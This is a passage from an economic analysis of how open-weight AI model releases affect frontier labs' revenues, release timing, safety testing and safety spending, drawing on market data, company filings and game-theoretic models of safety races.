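| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
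| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

*Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July 2026, so their figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, which may be less reliable. Figures from Taboga.*

The market fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025, chipmakers lost the most. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for the model underlying R1 and $294,000 on a later stage of training, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. DeepSeek's figures left out earlier research and trial runs, and analysts doubted them. But if training had become that cheap, labs would need far fewer chips.

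Moonshot made no such claim for Kimi K3, which it sold at close to frontier prices. Investors learned that there was one more capable supplier, and two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), suffered the worst losses. Until then, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on a leading index. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open-weight models, but their shares barely moved, presumably because they earn most of their money from other businesses.

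Taboga concludes that open-weight models move rents from one kind of company to another without abolishing them. A rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in the market. He argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also want software that connects the model to their files, enough computing power to answer quickly, and a supplier they can hold to a contract. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted it.

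The share prices are weak evidence for this. Both periods were during earnings season, and in July 2026 chip shares were already losing value and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga did not try to separate these effects from those of the models. He warns that the models may have done more damage than the falls show, since good news could have hidden part of it. The R1 figures also cover only one trading day, because January 24 was a Friday, while the Kimi K3 figures cover two.

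If rents only moved between companies, some companies should have gained. In Taboga's comparison for July 2026, only the phone maker Xiaomi's shares rose, by 3.9%. Moonshot, which had no listed shares, or the many businesses that buy AI may also have gained, but this can't be determined from the data. For chipmakers, revenue is more informative than share prices. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so cheap models had not reduced the demand for chips as investors feared.

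### A smaller share of a much larger market

Usage on OpenRouter fits Taboga's argument better. He tracked the closed models of four American labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All usage, trillion tokens | Four labs' closed models, trillion tokens | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

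*Estimates from Taboga.*

The four labs' usage grew nearly fortyfold in eighteen months. Almost all the fall in their share came in the last six months, when their usage almost tripled and everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. Customers seem to have used open-weight models largely for additional work, although some switched. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

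Tokens are a poor measure of profit, however, because their prices vary so much. In 2025 OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, the four labs' 23% of tokens in July 2026 would have brought in about 70% of the revenue. The true share was probably different, since prices had changed by then and the remaining 77% included some closed models from other companies. But the labs' share of revenue must have fallen much less than their share of tokens.

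OpenRouter also misses most of the market. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenRouter's figures leave out most of those sales, along with chat subscriptions and most contracts with large companies. These omissions make the frontier labs look weaker than they are. But OpenRouter also understates the use of open weights, because it can't count the use of models people have downloaded to their own machines.

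### Why companies give models away

Two products are complements if making one cheaper raises demand for the other. Suppose 100 customers would pay up to $5 for a job and another 300 would pay up to $3. The job needs $2 of computing from a cloud company and a model from a separate developer, which charges $2.50. At a total of $4.50, only the first 100 customers buy, and the cloud company takes in $200. If the model is free, all 400 buy, and the cloud company takes in $800. The cloud company might therefore profit from training a model and giving it away, even though the model would earn nothing.

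Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, is the clearest case of a company that profits from free models. Anyone who runs or adapts them needs chips, and Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else. It has also published the training data and recipes for some Nemotron models, which makes it easier for other companies to train their own. Amazon, which tuned Ergo for its own chips, has a similar motive. Alibaba charges customers to run its Qwen models on its cloud service. Outside developers have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen.

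OpenAI's reasons for releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 are less obvious, because OpenAI sells models. The released models are small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards, and OpenAI kept its best ones closed. A free small model could take sales from OpenAI's cheapest paid ones, but some of those customers might otherwise have chosen a Chinese model, and OpenAI may hope to sell them something more capable later. Taboga compares this to Oracle's purchase of MySQL, since in both cases the incumbent supplied the free product itself.

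A company can decide that its newest model is worth more closed even when it doesn't need to sell AI. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can benefit from cheap AI without selling any, and for years it made its Llama models widely available. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and a paid service. Meta offered a downloadable version, Muse Spark Open, only later.

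These companies can keep training free models when token prices fall, because income from chips, cloud services or advertising covers the expense. Moonshot has no comparable business. Its annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, although it was reportedly seeking a stock-market value of around $30 billion. If investors stopped funding it, it would have to find another sponsor or start charging for the models it now gives away.

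### The openness trap

Xu and colleagues show that forcing a developer to be more open about its model can lead it to raise its prices. This can leave society worse off, even though openness might be expected to cut the developer's profit and help everyone else. They call this the openness trap.

Their model has two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a fee, w, and a level of openness, η, which covers weights, documentation and tools. A second company, the deployer, adapts the model for its own product. It earns θ for each unit of use, and the number c measures how costly adaptation is. The more effort it puts in, the better its product and the more people use it. Its most profitable effort is

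Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c,

so it does more when the model is more open or the fee is lower.

In the second period, a rival developer offers another model at a low fee. The deployer's experience makes it cheaper to stay with the established developer, by an amount that depends on k. But everything the established developer published makes the rival's model easier to adapt. If both charge the low fee, the deployer stays only when kQ is at least as large as η.

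The developer's best strategy depends on k. When k is small, the developer does best by being fully open, charging a high fee and letting the deployer leave later. When k is larger, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less so that the deployer stays. When k is larger still, the developer charges a low fee and publishes more, because the deployer gains so much experience that leaving would be costly.

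This last strategy no longer works under a rule requiring full openness. The developer can't keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period. With the values Xu and colleagues use in their charts and k set at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the deployer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period effort rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the rival's model is easier to adapt. Total welfare falls by about 3%. The established developer's profit falls by 18%, from 9.5 to 7.8, while the rival earns 7.0 instead of nothing.

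In this example, openness moves profit to another developer, as Taboga's argument would suggest. But the trap occurs only in a narrow range. With the same values, the rule reduces welfare only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis allows. At lower values, it does no harm or helps. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the rival's model. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of both models fixed and leave out research spending, so their results can't show whether a developer with lower profits would build worse models or take less care over them.

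### What bond prices add

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked for effects on the wider economy in bond yields, the returns investors get from lending to governments and companies. He tracked yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. Relative to their trend, yields on 30-year American government bonds fell by 13–18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11–15 around open-weight ones. Yields on long-term corporate bonds moved in much the same way.

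One possible reason is that open-weight models let many more companies invest in their own AI, so more of them need to borrow. That would fit the idea that open weights spread profits more widely. But yields could also rise if investors expect open-weight models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. Björkegren does not claim to know which is right.

The difference between the two kinds of release is statistically significant (p < 0.01), and neither the models' test scores nor their country of origin explains it. The rise after open-weight releases is less certain, and in some checks he could not distinguish it from the general trend. With 47 releases in under three years, the periods also overlap heavily, and a typical trading day falls within about two of them. Other economic news could therefore easily affect the results. His evidence on technology companies' shares,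 which would bear more directly on who profits, was too noisy to support a conclusion.

### Do the labs have less to spend?

Anthropic's accounts are the most direct evidence of what has happened to a frontier lab's money.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
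| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 11% |

*The adjusted margin leaves out payments to staff in shares and some charitable gifts. First-quarter revenue and profit calculated from half-year totals.*

The much larger losses in some headlines are misleading. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, $94 billion of which was an accounting adjustment to financing agreements.

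Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, while the four labs' share of OpenRouter was collapsing. The company earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in late 2025, but about $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It returned to an operating loss in the third quarter because of about $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That money went to Anthropic's suppliers, where Taboga would expect much of the profit in AI to end up.

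Growth slowed to about 46% in the third quarter, but open-weight models may not be the main reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI and other rivals because customers disliked several of its Opus models, and he expects growth to pick up again. The third quarter ended on September 30, eight days after Anthropic cut the price of Opus and well before it cut Fable's, so these accounts show little about what the autumn price cuts cost.

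Price cuts could greatly reduce Anthropic's profit. An 11% margin on $17 billion of revenue is about $1.9 billion. If Anthropic's average price had been 10% lower, with the same usage and costs, it would have lost $1.7 billion of that. Lower prices should attract some extra usage, but serving it also costs money. Anthropic is more exposed than a company like Google because most of its revenue comes from charging for tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Taboga warns that margins at such companies could shrink before they have built up other businesses.

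Some of Anthropic's investors and customers share the concern. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early investor called customers' growing attention to their Claude bills a risk worth watching. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that strict Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. The warning is about regulation, but it would apply to the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models.

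None of this shows that research budgets have shrunk. Anthropic's revenue and operating losses imply that its total costs rose from about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $17 billion in the first half of 2026. These totals don't show how much went to research, but research spending could have fallen only if its share of costs dropped by more than four fifths, which is hard to believe of a company competing to build the best model. The evidence on OpenAI is more indirect. Its futures fell by more than Anthropic's after Kimi K3, and AP reports that Anthropic's rivals are also still struggling to make a profit, but neither fact shows whether OpenAI's research budget has shrunk.

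For now, if prices fall faster than costs, investors can cover the gap. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, far more than it had ever earned in profit. Investors provide such sums because they expect large profits later, so open-weight competition could reduce research funding by lowering those expectations long before it reduced revenue.

Anthropic's spending commitments make this more dangerous. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its original filing. If revenue fell short, it would still owe most of that money and would have to raise more from investors or cut what it can at short notice, such as hiring, experiments and safety testing.

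## Do open-weight releases make frontier labs release sooner?

Nobody has shown that an open-weight release led a frontier lab to sell a major model earlier than it had planned. After DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward, but the model that came out four days later was already on a public schedule. Gaps between major releases did shorten from 2024 to mid-2026, but gradually, and probably in part because AI has made the labs' own research faster.

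A lab can release a model sooner by cutting the wait after testing, shortening the testing, or speeding up the research. Suppose a lab finishes training a model on March 1, needs eight weeks to test it, and plans to start selling it on May 15. If a rival launches a strong model in mid-March, the lab could start selling as soon as testing ends, on April 26. It could also cut testing to four weeks and start on March 29. Faster research would bring forward the March 1 date itself, but that takes months, so it can't explain a launch within days of a rival's. All three make the launch earlier, but only shorter testing directly reduces safety work.

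### DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases" (post reproduced in Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025). OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31.

OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini on December 20 and opened them to outside safety researchers that day, according to Willison's live notes. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* says OpenAI was already aiming for the end of January. On January 17, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that o3-mini was final and would be available in "~a couple of weeks". OpenAI released it exactly two weeks later.

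R1 may have affected who could use o3-mini. Around January 23, Altman announced that people without a subscription would get it too. That would be a natural response to a free rival, though OpenAI could have decided it earlier. He may also have had other releases in mind. But the full o3 came out only on April 16, after OpenAI dropped its February plan not to sell it separately. Without the original dates, we can't tell whether OpenAI moved any launch.

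### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and the new model overtook Kimi K3 on a leading index. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs hold back finished models so they can respond to launches like this, but he found no public evidence that they do.

Anthropic didn't build Opus 5 in eight days. Its *System Card* (2026), a 193-page account of the model and its tests, describes monitoring during internal use and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes many customers who had early access and doesn't mention Kimi. At most, Kimi K3 could have brought the launch forward by days or perhaps a few weeks.

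Anthropic also had rivals with closed models to respond to. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and that Opus 5 was Anthropic's fourth model in less than two months, so a launch soon after Kimi's was likely anyway. If two labs each release a major model every 60 days on unrelated schedules, the chance that at least one does so in the eight days after a given date is about 25%. Over five notable open-weight launches, the chance that this happens at least once is about 76%.

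Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when Opus 5 came out. Moonshot had promised them for July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). No other host could offer the model yet, so Anthropic could have been responding to a capable new competitor or to the promise of open weights, but not yet to competition among hosts.

### Closed labs answering each other

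Closed labs have launched models much closer together than this. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than half an hour later. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI GPT-5.3 Codex Launch Within Minutes* reports that Anthropic made its announcement 15 minutes earlier than planned. This change affected publicity but had no effect on testing.

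The two companies again released models within hours of each other on September 22, which Nolan describes as a sign of their rivalry. A week later, OpenAI replaced one of its new models, GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf called GPT-6 Sol a dud and found its successor about as good as the more expensive Astra. OpenAI may have rushed GPT-6 Sol out to compete with Anthropic, but a quick improvement to a finished model would look the same from outside.

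The best-documented case of competitive pressure also involved closed rivals. In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT as Google and Anthropic gained on it, and it released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days after GPT-5.1. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week, and that the company had been building the model for many months. Extra staff or computing power can speed up the last stages of such a project, so her account is consistent with the code red having brought the release forward by a few weeks.

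### Did the gaps between releases shorten?

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103 days (GPT-4o to o1) | 116 days (Claude 3 to the second 3.5 Sonnet) | 300 days (Gemini 1.5 to 2.0) |
| 2025 | 74 days (o1 to GPT-5.2) | 80 days (3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5) | 171 days (Gemini 2.0 to 3) |
| To July 2026 | 53 days (GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6) | 61 days (Opus 4.5 to Opus 5) | 93 days (Gemini 3 to 3.1) |
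| From July 2026 | 66 days (GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 60 days (Opus 5 to Opus 5.5) | – |

*Average gaps between major releases, calculated from launch dates. The figures leave out small and restricted models. Anthropic's count only the Opus line from Opus 4.5 onwards, and OpenAI's leave out GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.*

R1 came out between the periods covered by the first two rows, so it could have contributed to the shorter gaps of 2025. But OpenAI's average gap fell by 28% from 2024 to 2025 and by another 28% in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's fell by 31% and then 24%. That looks more like a steady trend than a sudden drop after one release. After Kimi K3, Anthropic's gap hardly changed and OpenAI's grew.

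The last row is fragile because it rests on two gaps at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Counting GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol would cut OpenAI's average from 66 days to 33. A steady trend doesn't rule out an effect from open-weight models, since new ones came out throughout these years and could have put constant pressure on the labs. There was no period without them for comparison.

The time between releases has also shortened partly because releases now make smaller improvements. OpenAI took more than two years to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but then released several numbered updates within a year. As with Firefox's six-week release cycle, more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster development.

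### How long do labs test their models?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Eight people involved in testing described the change, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called it "reckless". A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

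OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation can let a lab run more tests in a day, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which may be what took two months with GPT-4.

The accounts disagree about which competitors OpenAI was worried about. TechBriefly names open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, while City AM and *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, published by The Decoder, name Google, Meta and xAI. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time, so both versions include open-weight competition, but neither shows how much it contributed.

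Later evidence on testing time is thin, because labs rarely publish the dates when their tests began and ended. OpenAI executives told Fortune that selected customers had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks before launch, but those customers were testing its performance. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026 and released it 13 days later, though internal tests could have started long before the announcement. Nolan reports that Anthropic claimed Opus 5.5 had undergone the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far and evaluations by outside groups, but that claim doesn't show how long the testing took.

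Even with full dates, testing time would be hard to define. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and bases its final decision on the version it intends to release. If a model isn't more capable than those it has already assessed, it may skip slow studies, such as trials that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. A lab that releases more small upgrades can therefore spend less time testing each one without lowering its standards, although it could misjudge which upgrades are small.

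### AI is speeding up the research itself

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

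Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the main estimate in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability.

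METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

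This acceleration could explain the shorter gaps even without pressure from open-weight rivals. If a lab releases a model after each fixed amount of improvement, doubling the pace of improvement would cut an 80-day gap to 40 days, and the lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup would cut it to 57. Anthropic's average gap fell from 80 days to about 60. Rivalry may still have contributed indirectly by giving the lab a reason to use AI in its research as heavily as it could.

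Faster development can also make testing harder even if the schedule doesn't change. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, and it decided that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. This disagreement became public only in November, more than three months after Opus 5 went on sale.

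### Strong models that labs held back

Labs don't always sell their best model as soon as they can. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that Mythos improved on Opus 4.6 by about eight points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Holding back such a large improvement meant giving up a lot of revenue.

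DeepSeek published V4 later in April, yet Anthropic did not offer a model comparable to Mythos Preview to all its customers until June. Even then, it released the model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with restricted access. But V4 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic lost less by waiting than it would have if an open-weight model had been nearly as good. The risk of distillation can also make waiting more attractive.

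Governments can delay a model too. Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market on June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass its safeguards and the American government imposed export controls. Forlini reports that it returned on June 30 with stronger security. For those 18 days, competition did not determine whether Anthropic could sell its best general model.

### How to detect an effect of open weights

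The most useful evidence would be launch plans written before an open-weight release. Altman's post of January 17, 2025 is a rare public example, and it suggests that R1 did not change o3-mini's date. A regulator or court with access to internal schedules could compare planned and actual dates for dozens of launches and see whether labs brought dates forward more often after strong open-weight releases than at other times.

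Researchers would also need to separate the effect of openness from that of ordinary competition. They could compare how labs respond to open-weight and closed models of similar ability and price. They could also check whether labs respond when a model launches or when its weights are published, which was eleven days later for Kimi K3 and about twelve for K3.1 Pro. A lab that responds at launch might have done the same for any strong rival, but a response that begins only once independent hosts can sell the model would suggest that the weights mattered. Labs can anticipate a promised release of weights, so an unexpected one would be a better test.

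Open weights should also have their largest effect on small, cheap models, where customers can switch most easily. The theory would fit better if labs released models like GPT-6 Luna sooner, but not their most capable ones, than if they released everything sooner. To find out whether safety testing suffered, researchers would need to know when testing of each model began, when the lab fixed the final version and when the model went on sale. They would also need to know which tests the lab ran, since a shorter testing period could mean either better automation or less care.

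## What do economic models predict about competition and safety spending?

Economic models disagree about whether competition makes AI developers less careful. In most models of a race to build a powerful AI first, extra competitors raise the risk of an accident. But if companies lose customers after accidents, competition can increase safety spending, and falling prices can raise or lower it. These models can't forecast what a particular lab will do, but they are useful for showing which assumptions a prediction depends on. Labs publish too little about their testing to settle the question with data.

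### Winning by taking less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of a safety race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3.

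Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a careful rival as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. The teams are in equilibrium when none could do better by changing its own level of safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. Giving up a little safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The more rivals a team has, the less it therefore expects to lose by reducing safety.

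| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

*Probability of disaster when e = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and if ability matters a lot, extra teams make it less likely that a weak one wins.

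In the model, when every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and if its lead shrinks to 0.2, it chooses 0.2. An open-weight rival that shortens a frontier lab's lead should therefore make the lab less careful. But the model assumes the value of winning is fixed, and an open-weight rival may well reduce that value.

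Teams also take more care when losing would be less bad for them, for example because the winner has promised to share its profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that such pledges can in theory guarantee complete safety if firms make them before anyone has a clear lead.

### What happens when the prize shrinks

A simple illustration shows what can happen when a new rival also lowers the value of winning. Each of n labs has the same budget and spends a share s of it on safety and the rest, x = 1 − s, on speed. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' spending on speed. With probability s, the winner avoids an accident and earns a prize V; otherwise it has an accident and loses L. The other labs neither gain nor lose anything.

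If the other labs together spend X on speed, a lab's expected payoff is

x/(x + X) × [V − x(V + L)].

The fraction is the lab's chance of winning, and the bracket is what winning is worth on average, after allowing for accidents. Spending more on speed increases the fraction but reduces the bracket. At the best choice of x, the gain from a little more speed equals the loss:

X/(x + X)² × [V − x(V + L)] = x/(x + X) × (V + L).

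The labs are identical, so in the symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same x, and X = (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives x = (n − 1)V/((2n − 1)(V + L)). The share that goes to safety is therefore

s = n/(2n − 1) + (n − 1)L/((2n − 1)(V + L)).

| Labs | Prize V | Share spent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.733 |

*Illustration with an accident cost L of 25.*

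Adding a third lab lowers the share of its budget that each lab spends on safety. A smaller prize raises that share, because the harm from an accident is then larger relative to what a lab could win. If an open-weight developer joined the race and halved the prize, the safety share would not change. The two effects cancel exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but they always work in opposite directions. The shares are unrealistically high because the example treats the share of the budget spent on safety as the probability of avoiding an accident.

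Safety spending depends on the size of the prize only relative to the cost of an accident, L. If both halve, perhaps because most of L is lost future profit, two labs spend the same 0.733 on safety as before. Cheaper tokens could therefore reduce a lab's income without making it spend more on safety.

Safety spending can also fall while its share of the budget rises. Two labs with budgets of $10 billion would each spend $7.33 billion on safety, or 73%, when the prize is 100. If the prize halved and investors cut each budget to $5 billion, the share would rise to 78% but safety spending would fall to $3.89 billion. With the prize halved, any budget cut of more than about 6% would reduce safety spending.

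### Safety as a selling point

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary failures and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. Its results could apply to a travel agency's chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice, but not to an AI that escapes its developers' control.

In the model, one provider, such as a frontier lab, sells access to its AI to several competing companies. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each company over the fee. The companies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the companies money through fines and damaged reputations. Safety training makes accidents rarer, but each extra dollar spent on it reduces them by less than the one before.

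Competing companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although they only move from one company to another. Similarly, software vendors patched faster when their competitors shared a flaw.

More competitors can make products less safe, however. Suppose the companies' products are moderately similar (γ = 0.5, on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical) and the cost of accidents falls in proportion to total safety training (β = 1). Tsoy's formulas then imply that each of two companies aims for a level of safety 15% above the industry's optimum. With five companies, each aims for 53% above the optimum for an industry of five, but this level is 17% lower than with two companies. It is lower because competition reduces each company's sales,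 so each has less to protect. With enough companies, the provider may do so much training for all of them that they add none, and beyond that point more companies mean more safety.

The industry's optimum is also a poor standard for the public, since it leaves out any harm to consumers that companies don't have to pay for.

The provider may invest too little in training even from the industry's point of view, because its training helps every company but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit. If it gets half the benefit, and its training carries over only moderately well to the companies' own tasks (ρ = 0.5), it may do only about a quarter as much training as would be best for the industry. Companies that also do their own training make up the shortfall, so their products are no less safe, but the training costs more than necessary. If companies rely entirely on the provider, products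 can end up less safe than the industry would want.

Open-weight alternatives reduce a closed-model provider's fees but leave its safety investment unchanged. The fee depends on how much better the closed model is than a company's next-best option. Suppose a closed model is worth $100 to a company, or $110 with extra safety training, and the two sides split the gain equally. Without an open-weight alternative, the training raises the fee from $50 to $55. If the company could instead get $60 of value from a free open-weight model, the training would raise the fee from $20 to $25. The provider earns much less, but the training still adds $5 to its fee.

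Price pressure could undo this result in two ways. Companies might switch to the open-weight model and lose the benefit of the provider's safety training, which generally leaves them with less safety training in total. Or the provider might leave the market because fees no longer cover its costs. In Tsoy's model, the provider pays for inference and safety training but not for building the AI model, so falling fees would stop covering a real frontier lab's costs sooner.

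### When rivals slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the kind of disaster that Tsoy leaves out. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster can happen whenever the better of the two AIs is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, the firms can watch each other and respond.

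A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's improves. If both firms slow from racing speed, 1, to the speed of safety knowledge, g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, because its rival's slower progress also does it less damage. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α. Whether the firms race depends on how these two amounts compare with the rate of disaster, λ.

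Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and λ is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The two amounts are then 0.5 and 1. If λ is below 0.5, the firms race, and keeping pace with safety ("pacing") is not an equilibrium. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, because a rival that always races would catch up and keep going. If λ is above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always raced.

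Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can cooperate at much lower levels of danger. Firms also cooperate more easily if they care more about the future.

Fiercer competition for customers can also help. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 while g stays at 0.5, the lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because racing together has become less profitable. The upper threshold does not move, so a firm is no more willing than before to slow down alone. This is encouraging for labs under pressure from cheap rivals, but the model has only two firms, so it doesn't cover whether their cooperation would survive if a third entered.

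### How much faster do rivals go?

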